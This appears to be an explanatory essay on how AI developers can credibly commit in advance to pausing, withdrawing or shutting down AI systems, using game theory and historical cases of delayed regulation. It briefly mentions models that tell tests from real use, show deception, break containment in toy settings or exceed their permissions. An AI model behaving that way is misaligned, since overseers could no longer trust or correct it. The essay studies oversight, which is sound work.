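# Committing in advance to interrupt or shut down AI systems

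## What a commitment to stop an AI system is

A commitment to stop an AI system is a promise, made before any emergency, to interrupt the system if a stated danger appears. AI developers publish such promises in their safety policies, and some of their leaders now ask for rules that would hold every company to the same limits. Stopping here covers any deliberate interruption: restricting who may use a system, pausing its training, withdrawing it from customers or shutting it down.

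The difficulty is timing. A developer gives up nothing by promising to stop a system it has not yet built, but by the time the danger appears, the system may be earning a lot of money, customers may depend on it, and rivals may be a few months behind. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time), argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer, because the others would carry on. Investment adds to the pressure. The paper cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with obligations lasting years.

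Rivals can also undercut a company that spends on safety, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives as a reason why voluntary commitments tend to erode. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom, but he also describes a force in the other direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is an interested party's account of his own firm. The mechanism is plausible for practices that cost little, but a long stop would cost much more.

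### What there is to stop

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. This takes data centres full of specialised chips. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra at the Stargate facility in Texas, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and suitable computers can then run the model, which is called inference. When a user types in a question, the chips compute an answer from the weights without changing them.

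Someone can therefore stop training without stopping inference. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two Berkeley professors interviewed by Nautilus, want to build that separation into the hardware. They and their co-authors propose that for about ten years chipmakers stop making chips that can train new frontier models, and instead make chips that are practical only for inference. Existing models would keep answering questions during the pause.

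An agent is a model that acts through software tools over many steps with little supervision. It might read files, write and run code, and send messages, so an operator who interrupts it may also have to deal with half-finished work.

The possible stops run from a restriction that one customer notices to the destruction of the model.

| Stop | What ends | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | One customer's use | Everybody else's use |
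| Removing a function | One kind of request, or access to one tool | The rest of the model's work |
| Narrowing access | Use by the general public | Use by approved customers and the developer's own staff |
| Withdrawing the model | All use outside the company | Internal use, and training of a successor |
| Ceasing all inference | Every run of the model | Storage of the weights, and so a later restart |
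| Pausing training | Further changes to the weights | Use of models that already exist |
| Deleting the weights | The model, if no other copy exists | Other models, and any copy held elsewhere |

These measures address different dangers. Suspending an account may be enough against a single criminal user, but it does nothing about a model that misbehaves for everybody. Pausing training does not affect a model that customers already have, and withdrawing a model from the public does not address what a company's own agents may do inside the company. Most of these measures are reversible, though they lead to lost time and business. Deletion is permanent for anyone who deletes their last copy. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, can stop its own use and service but cannot recall the copies that others have taken.

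Developers' promises differ in which of these acts they cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the published policies in which developers tie a model's capabilities to safeguards or pauses. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability, but its policy did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". All three could fairly be called promises to stop, but OpenAI's applies to future models and xAI's to a system in operation.

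### The five parts of an advance commitment

A workable commitment has to specify what the promiser will do, what condition triggers it, who decides whether the condition is met, how the stop takes place, and what must be true before work resumes. Many commitments take the form "if a model can do X, we stop until safeguard Y is in place". This form includes the promise, the trigger and the condition for resuming, but on its own it leaves open who judges whether the model can do X and whether anyone is able to carry out the stop.

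The trigger is the part of a promise most likely to fail. Writing about threats between adversaries in *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained that if the limits are not carefully and objectively defined, both sides will find, when the moment comes, that they share an interest in deciding that nobody has crossed them. He gives an example from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe after the Second World War. In 1950 the agency in charge announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was not believable, because the agency had not fixed the base figures and fixing them would take judgement, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A developer that promises to stop at "unacceptable risk" without saying how it will measure the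 risk has much the same problem.

Making a commitment precise, as Schelling recommends, may require the parties to tie it to something they can observe, even if that is not what they care about, and to accept an arbitrary line. A trigger for stopping an AI system will often be a test score or a logged event used as a proxy for danger, so it can stop a safe system or fail to stop a dangerous one.

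Who decides matters because the person who suffers most from a stop is the least likely to order one. Schelling observed that a principal can hand a decision to an agent with different incentives. For example, a car insurer can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than the driver it insures, because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later accidents. An outside body with authority over a stop could similarly make the commitment more convincing, if its own reputation depended on acting.

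The means of stopping an AI system must exist before they are needed. A standing ability to stop a system quickly is commonly called a kill switch, though in practice it may be a set of procedures, permissions and controls rather than a single device. If the commitment includes a condition for resuming, the promiser knows that a stop has an end, and everyone else knows that it won't end merely because it has become expensive.

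A proposal from November 2026 can test the scheme. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach "a certain concrete milestone", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The trigger would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal has a promise that is clear in outline, a measurable quantity for the trigger and a condition for resuming. But Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect, and Business Standard mentions no body that would judge whether a company had reached the limit or researchers had met the milestone. Perplexity is also a stand-in of the kind Schelling described, since nobody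 objects to good text prediction in itself.

A sentence in Amodei's November essay is at the other extreme. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, says he believes safe AI is possible, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The sentence may well be sincere, but the trigger is a change in the company's own opinion and the company judges whether that has happened, so an outsider has nothing to check.

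### Why a good plan stops being good

Even a sincere promise with all five parts can fail, because carrying it out may no longer be the best choice when the time comes. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when its maker adopts it but not when it has to be carried out. The classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). According to the background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize, the article's key insight is that many policy decisions suffer from this problem.

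Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once houses stand, the sensible thing for a government to do is to protect them with dams and levees. People build because they expect this protection if enough of them do. Announcing beforehand that the government will never pay for levees would be the right policy, but nobody would believe it, because everyone can see that the government will want to build them once the houses are there. The outcome changes only if a law forbids the houses. Patents pose the same problem. A state that wants inventions should promise inventors a period of exclusive rights, but once an invention exists, it would do best for the public to cancel the patent and let everybody use it.

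The mathematics shows exactly what goes missing. Take two periods. Let *S* be the welfare of society, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies in each period, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ what people decide in each. People look ahead, so their early decision *x*₁ depends partly on the later policy π₂ that they expect; write *X*₁ and *X*₂ for the functions that give the decisions. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as a fact and chooses π₂ so that

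(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

The policy that is best over both periods has to satisfy a longer condition:

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ + (∂*X*₁/∂π₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)] = 0.

The extra term accounts for how the expected later policy affected people's earlier decisions. By the second period those decisions have already been made, so a government choosing afresh leaves the term out. The two conditions agree only if the later policy does not affect earlier decisions, or if that effect does not change welfare.

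The problem doesn't depend on selfishness or short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott assume a government that pursues an agreed social goal and takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with identical tastes. A promise to stop an AI system is therefore not safe just because the people who made it are responsible.

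The flood plain problem can also arise with AI. Banks and hospitals might build their operations around a model because they expect the developer never to withdraw it. The more of them do so, the more harm a withdrawal would cause, and the stronger the reasons for leaving the model running. If they had expected the developer to stop it promptly, they would have kept a substitute ready, and stopping would have done little harm. Promising to stop a model also brings the developer immediate benefits, such as the trust of regulators or the willingness of staff to join. Once the developer has those benefits, they no longer give it a reason to stop the model, except insofar as breaking the promise would harm the developer in future.

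### Giving up options and raising the price of breaking one's word

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in future, and a credible commitment as one that the other side believes. In game theory, the other side believes the pledge because it will be rational for the promiser to keep it when the time comes. A promiser therefore needs some way of changing the choice it will face later. The paper is about a state that wants to reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but the definition also applies to a developer and the public.

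Schelling had put the underlying idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He repeated the line in the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and recalled much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had come up with the idea in graduate school and thought of it simply as commitment. His standard example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Firmly refusing to pay more achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying at $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total. That is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse, and the seller can see this.

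The bet adds a penalty for breaking one's word, but a person can also remove the option of breaking it. Schelling's examples include the burnt bridge, the time lock on a bank vault, which the staff cannot open early even at gunpoint, and two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and then make the island useless. Patell and Guest use the term foreclosure guarantee for a step that makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. The inference-only chip is an attempt at one, because a developer with no chips fit for training does not need willpower to refrain from training. Both kinds of step are pre-commitments, actions taken now that make a later stop more likely.

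Schelling was mostly concerned with threats, which never have to be carried out if they work. A promise to stop may have to be kept in full, at a heavy loss to the developer, without any adversary backing down. Schelling treats promises separately, and remarks that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right is useful because a firm that nobody could sue could not borrow or sign a contract, since nobody could make it keep its word. By the same reasoning, a developer that wants others to believe its promise to stop has an interest in giving somebody the power to enforce it.

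A cost holds someone to a commitment only if it falls when they break it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will face only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger at a broken pledge. Or they can sink costs by spending beforehand on something like mobilising troops, whatever they do afterwards. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the distinction to AI, giving a public commitment to test models as an example of tying hands and a large investment in testing facilities as an example of sinking costs.

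Money that a developer has already spent on a testing laboratory is gone whether it stops or continues, so spending it does not by itself give the developer a reason to keep a promise to stop. The spending may show outsiders that the company is serious. Patell and Guest doubt even this in the case of states, because an actor with bad intentions will pay the same upfront cost and wait if the eventual prize is large enough. Spending beforehand helps more directly if it makes stopping cheaper, for instance by paying for a substitute that customers can switch to.

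### How large a penalty would have to be

A small invented example shows what tying hands requires. A developer has promised to stop when a trigger is met, and the trigger has now been met. By continuing, it would gain *G* = 6, in arbitrary units, after allowing for any losses that it expects to suffer itself. If it continues, an authority imposes a penalty *P* with probability *q*. The developer and its allies then plead for mercy, and with probability *r* the authority waives the penalty. The penalty that the developer should expect is therefore *q*(1 − *r*)*P*, and it has a reason to stop only if

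*q*(1 − *r*)*P* ≥ *G*.

With *q* and *r* both at 0.5, only a quarter of the nominal penalty counts. *P* must therefore be at least 24, four times the developer's gain. The table varies one or two of the figures at a time.

| Situation | *G* | *q* | *r* | Smallest *P* that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 |
| The authority never waives | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 12 |
| The penalty is certain and final | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
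| The authority waives nine times in ten | 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 120 |
| Rivals stop too, and the gain shrinks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

The inequality assumes that the developer treats a risk of loss as equal to the average loss, which a cautious board might not do. The figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly a penalty becomes less of a deterrent when enforcement is uncertain. In the starting case, a fine of 20 would not be enough to deter a developer who stands to gain 6.

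Schelling anticipated that the holder of a penalty might agree to waive it. The seller of the house can find the third person with whom the buyer made the bet and offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. A contractual penalty often just moves the negotiation to somebody else. Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, so that buying them all off becomes too expensive. A single regulator that would share the blame for a sudden loss of an AI service is a poor choice to hold the penalty, because it would have its own reason to waive it.

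*P* also has a ceiling. Schelling notes that a contractor with no assets cannot make a convincing promise to pay damages. A company can lose no more than it has, and the people who run it can usually lose less. Meanwhile, *G* may rise. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, the power shift problem, in which enormous economic growth from powerful AI could make sums that look very large today look trivial later. A penalty fixed in dollars could fall far short a few years later, just when the systems had become more dangerous. Patell and Guest add that intentions can also change, because the people in charge change. The directors who made the promise may have retired by the time the trigger is met, and their successors will decide based on the gain they see.

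The last row of the table shows why so many proposals ask all developers to stop together. If most of *G* consists of not falling behind, a common stop removes most of the temptation to continue, and a penalty of 4 is enough where 24 was needed before. But *G* could also grow, because a developer that continues while everyone else has stopped might pull far ahead and take its rivals' customers. Schelling described this case as a game in which both players prefer joint restraint to joint defection, but each does better by cheating if the other holds back. If the players choose at the same moment, both need to be able to make enforceable promises. An agreement among developers lowers the penalty needed only if they can see whether the others are complying and can respond quickly if one does not. Splitting a large stop into small ones would help, on Schelling's reasoning about bargains in instalments,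 because each party then risks only one step at a time.

### The cost of binding oneself

All of these devices give up flexibility that is sometimes useful. Suppose a developer has bound itself to stop all inference within an hour if its model breaks into an outside network, and the model does so in a minor way while hospitals are using it to fend off a cyberattack. The developer must then switch off the hospitals' defence, even though whoever wrote the rule did not foresee this case. The case is plausible, since Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. Schelling saw the same danger in bargaining, where a party that commits itself too firmly may be stuck in a position with no way out except breakdown.

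Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands over going to war, because a state that cannot back out may end up in the wrong war. On his reading, every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough for a member to stay out of a conflict without breaking the treaty, and given that wording, there have been no clear violations. Reiter is replying partly to Fearon, who had advised leaders to prefer tying hands to sinking costs where they can. Similarly, an AI developer that makes a loosely worded promise to stop a system may never break the promise and never stop a system, so a clean record of compliance is weak evidence that the promise binds.

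Kydland and Prescott showed that a binding rule can do better than the free choice of a policymaker who is competent, well-meaning and understands the economy. Economists had thought discretion was bound to win because, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* explains, a central bank with a free hand could always adopt whatever a good rule would prescribe. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank with a free hand is therefore tempted to create a little surprise inflation. Because people expect this, prices rise by the amount they expect and unemployment stays at its natural rate. A bank bound to stable prices would have the same unemployment and less inflation.

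The result still holds if the rule specifies in advance what happens under different observable conditions, as an if-then commitment does. The hospital case is still a problem because nobody wrote that condition into the rule. An exemption for emergencies would solve it, but would also let any developer claim an emergency, which would raise *r* in the example above.

How much flexibility to keep depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, where an error can be catastrophic and final, and says that actors elsewhere will weigh credibility against flexibility according to the stakes. Many mistaken stops of an AI system would do less harm. A developer that pauses training for a month on a false alarm loses that month and falls somewhat behind its rivals, but then resumes. This favours strict rules for brief, reversible stops, and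 more room for judgement about suddenly shutting down services on which lives depend or deleting weights.

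## Why institutions may delay until harm occurs

A developer or regulator can also stop a system too late without deciding to break its commitment, because harm may occur while it waits for better evidence or after it has grown used to warnings. There are several arguments that institutions will usually be late in this way. They rely on different mechanisms, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

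### Control comes early and knowledge comes late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is plain, so many firms and people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads. The dilemma resembles the flood plain problem, except that people who build on a flood plain know that the river floods.

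Developers do not always lose control of a technology as they learn more about it. A developer that runs a model only in its own data centres is still technically able to withdraw it years later. With an open-weight model, the developer loses control on the day of release, before anybody has learned much from its use. Collingridge concluded that people should worry less about forecasting and choose technologies that can be easily corrected if the choice turns out to be wrong.

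The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, the evidence is slow partly because tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers also have information about their training data and internal tests that outsiders lack.

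Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. In September 2026, US senator John Kennedy said that an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). A rule can also become outdated soon after a government adopts it. For example, some governments decide which models to regulate by the amount of computing used in training, but developers can now improve a model's answers by using more computing when it runs.

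The evidence dilemma describes the choice well, but waiting may still be avoidable. The companies, which have the most to lose from a stop, already have some of the missing evidence, and governments can require them to disclose it. Developers can also make if-then commitments, so that they wait only for evidence that a condition set in advance has been met. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for dangers that models do not yet pose, without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

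### Waiting for a sign that nobody can dispute

People who see a danger may still hold back because nobody else is reacting. In 2017 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this idea to AI that could match people at almost any mental task. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10 per cent of the time. When three real participants sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

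Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out, even though most alarms are false. He expects no such alarm for AI, because people will be able to dispute any sign that comes before the end. For example, some people had expected that a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, experts mostly learned that chess didn't require it. Machines will tend to achieve first the impressive feats whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so there will often be an honest argument for dismissing them.

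One argument against postponing research on AI safety also applies to a decision to stop an AI system. A board that waits for a result that every expert accepts as dangerous may wait forever.

Grace (2021), who studies forecasts about AI, disputes the account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks people often leave a building because someone in authority has told them to, or because the noise is unbearable. In her view, embarrassment slows a group's response to danger but doesn't prevent it. People gradually gather evidence, a few speak up early and risk ridicule, and others follow. Countries restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after this kind of process, without any single moment when everyone agreed.

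Grace's examples refute the claim that groups never act on disputed evidence, but they don't show that groups act in time, and she concedes that the usual process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI. The smoke experiment is also weak evidence of what a company will do over months, with staff whose job is to look for danger. Grace's more useful point is that people build alarms and decide beforehand what everyone should do when they ring. People don't look frightened when they write a cautious rule long before an emergency, and the rule later gives whoever follows it an excuse to act. This is a reason to commit in advance even where nobody is tempted to cheat.

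### Who loses from a stop

Stopping an AI system does immediate, serious harm to a few firms, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people, most of whom will never know that it protected them. The firms therefore have a strong reason to organise against it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that laws with this pattern need a skilled campaigner to pass, often helped by a scandal or crisis. Bengio and colleagues describe the same imbalance for companies, which have less reason to spend on safety when the harm is delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties.

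American drug law fits Wilson's account well. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had not tested the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The 1906 drug law did not require a safety test, and the Food and Drug Administration had grounds to seize the product only because the company had labelled it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. Congress had been considering a replacement for the 1906 law since 1933, but legislators added a requirement for evidence of safety only after the disaster. President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, and it obliged companies to give the agency that evidence before they sold a new drug.

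The deaths led to a law partly because reformers had already spent five years on a bill and had it ready when the public became angry. The case supports the prediction that harm breaks a political deadlock, but it also suggests that what an institution can do after a disaster depends on what people prepared beforehand.

With AI, customers who depend on a model would also object to losing it, so the opposition may extend beyond a few firms.

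### When a regulator has the power and holds back

A regulator may choose not to use its power to intervene even when the conditions for using it are met, which is called forbearance. One reason is that if the regulator stops a product, everyone can see the disruption and who ordered it, but nobody can point to the accident that did not happen. The regulator may also want to hide its own mistakes. The economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor (1993) modelled bank supervisors who keep a failing bank open because closing it would reveal that they had supervised it badly.

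The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to tell forbearance from an honest misjudgement. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and Boeing began working on new software. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

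China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That same day, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data, and kept the order in force for 20 months.

After the first crash, the FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft, knew of the fault and had a worrying estimate of the risk. It did act, relying on instructions to pilots that it believed would control the risk until the software was ready. No other country grounded the aircraft after the first crash either, so the FAA's closeness to Boeing can't be the whole explanation for the delay, although foreign regulators usually relied on the judgement of the agency that had certified the aircraft. The FAA's clearest failing was to treat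 the instructions as a sufficient temporary measure without firm evidence that pilots could follow them in an emergency.

### How people get used to warnings

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation gradually comes to accept signs of danger as ordinary. After the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found hot-gas damage to the rubber seals (O-rings) in the joints of its booster rockets, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely. More damage followed, and they accepted that too. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning. NASA managers challenged the advice,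 the company's managers overruled their own engineers, and Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan found that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable in light of the one before. She did not find them knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. The mechanism is hard to guard against because it can operate without anyone behaving badly.

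The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last were some evidence that it was safe, but much less than people felt they were. Suppose the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row would then be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. A long run of success can therefore occur even when the risk is one that nobody would knowingly accept. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that has often exceeded its permissions without doing damage.

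Vaughan studied one organisation in great depth, so her evidence can't establish how often this happens, but it does show how an institution can cross a threshold without noticing. The standard changed from "no damage to the seals" to "no more damage than we have seen before". Developers could similarly dismiss a test score that was meant to trigger a stop, by deciding after the result that the test was too easy or measured the wrong thing. They might be right, as with chess, but an outsider can judge this better if the developer wrote down beforehand what would count as a faulty test.

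### The case for waiting

People remember these disasters, but few study the many cases in which institutions delayed acting on a warning and no disaster followed. A list of disasters that followed ignored warnings therefore cannot show that waiting is usually a mistake.

Waiting can be the right choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness, for example by damming a valley. If the work cannot be undone and the builders will later know more about what the valley is worth, waiting has extra value because it keeps both choices open. This is true even for someone who does not mind taking risks. In their example the irreversible step is to go ahead, but the same reasoning applies equally to delaying a decision to stop an AI system if the stop would be hard to undo.

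A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that evidence will soon settle whether a system is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *h* the harm it would do before the evidence arrives, and *c* the benefit lost by stopping now if it turns out to be safe. Stopping now is better than waiting if

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If the probability of harm is *p* = 0.1 and the size of the harm is *h* = 50, the expected loss from waiting is 5. Stopping causes a loss *c* if the system would have been harmless, so the expected loss from stopping is (1 − *p*)*c*. If the developer can resume as soon as the evidence is in, *c* might be only 2, which makes the expected loss 1.8, so the developer should pause. If the stop is permanent, *c* might be 100, which makes the expected loss 90, so the developer should wait. But if *h* is 5,000, the expected loss from waiting is 500, and even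 a permanent stop is worthwhile.

These invented figures assume that the evidence arrives whether or not the system is running, which is not always true. If researchers can learn about a danger only by studying the system in use, a complete stop delays the evidence as well as the harm. Advocates of waiting to intervene can also fairly argue that an early pause in AI development would have deprived safety researchers of the more capable models they needed to study. A trial with a small group of users might provide the evidence at much less risk.

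False alarms also do harm, because people stop heeding warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In 1976 the US government responded to an outbreak of swine flu at an army base by vaccinating more than 40 million people. The feared epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. If a regulator orders an AI company to stop because of a danger that does not materialise, its next order may be harder to enforce.

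### Stops before anyone was hurt

Institutions do sometimes act before harm occurs. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics, produced toxins or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses, though nobody was known to have fallen ill. Scientists observed the moratorium until they met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. There they agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had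 feared.

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best counterexample to the claim that institutions act only after harm, although the circumstances were unusually favourable. It covered a narrow set of experiments, was due to be reconsidered on a set date and did little more than delay the participants' work. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true once commercial interests had entered the field. AI developers work under similar commercial interests.

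The US pause on gain-of-function research is a less clear example. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Scientists had been arguing about this work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu transmissible between ferrets. But when the White House announced the pause, it cited recent safety incidents at federal laboratories. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox at a laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus. Nobody became ill, and the incidents did not involve gain-of-function experiments. The government acted before any proven harm from the research it paused, but only after embarrassing accidents elsewhere. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when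 it had a new system for reviewing such projects.

A near miss can therefore be enough to make institutions act. It will help most when people have already worked out how to respond, since people had been arguing about the ferret experiments for three years before the accidents.

### Signs that AI systems have already shown

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, argues that AI developers should already have stopped. It imagines an if-then commitment written in 2020 that called for a pause if AI showed what looked like deception, broke out of containment in a toy example or could act as an agent to some degree. According to the essay, models have now done all these things or come close. It concludes that developers should act as if they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary precautions and developers have put them in place.

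The obvious objection is that nobody made this commitment. The essay lists only signs that had already appeared, and anyone can say in hindsight that past events should have been tripwires. A real list from 2020 would have included signs that still haven't appeared, and perhaps some that appeared and proved harmless. The wording is also very loose. "Some degree" of ability to act as an agent covers both a useful office assistant and a system that could attack a power grid. A developer committed to those words would probably have stopped too early or argued that they meant something else.

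The essay replies that a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, and need not wait until the danger is certain. This is sensible for a short pause, given the calculation above. But it is an argument about what developers should do now, and it doesn't depend on the imaginary promise.

There is some evidence that people changed their view of a sign after it appeared. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2017 essay that people had once named a win at Go as a sign they would see shortly before the end. When one commenter asked who had said so, another replied that it had certainly been on his own list. Yudkowsky also reported that leading scientists would believe general AI was near when a machine seemed smart in conversation, and many users would say today's chatbots do. But these are recollections and paraphrases about how soon general AI would arrive, and nobody quoted there had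 promised to stop anything. They are better evidence that people move their thresholds than that developers broke a promise.

### Telling prudent waiting from delay

An institution waiting sensibly should be able to say what it is waiting for. Yudkowsky suggests asking anyone who says it is too early to act for a schedule of what they would do and when. If they have none, he infers that they are procrastinating. For a developer, that schedule would name the test or study that could change its decision, when it expects a result, and which result would lead it to stop. The developer would also have to fund the work. A developer that says the evidence is weak while refusing outsiders the access they need to improve it is not waiting for information in Arrow and Fisher's sense.

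The date of a revision helps show whether a developer has reinterpreted a threshold to suit a model's results. A developer that raises its threshold before it knows how a new model scores, and explains why the old one was wrong, may simply have learned something. But if the change comes a week after the model exceeded the old threshold, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the result drove it. The best evidence would come from many such decisions, including revisions that made a threshold stricter, because an institution that is really learning should sometimes find that it has been too relaxed.

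A prudent institution will also limit the harm while it waits and avoid making it harder to stop later. The recombinant DNA scientists did both by putting off the riskiest experiments until they had discussed them. The FAA did only part of this. It had a temporary measure and expected a software fix, but it let more 737 MAX aircraft enter service in the meantime. A developer still studying a possible danger in its model could similarly hold off on signing up hospitals until it has the answer.

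## What should trigger a stop

A developer that commits in advance to stopping an AI system has to choose what will trigger the stop. The trigger could be what the model is able to do, how much risk experts think it poses, or an incident that has already happened. It could also be a missing safeguard or the expiry of someone's permission to run the system. These triggers apply at different stages, and each leaves a reluctant developer different ways to argue that it has not yet been met.

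### Kinds of trigger

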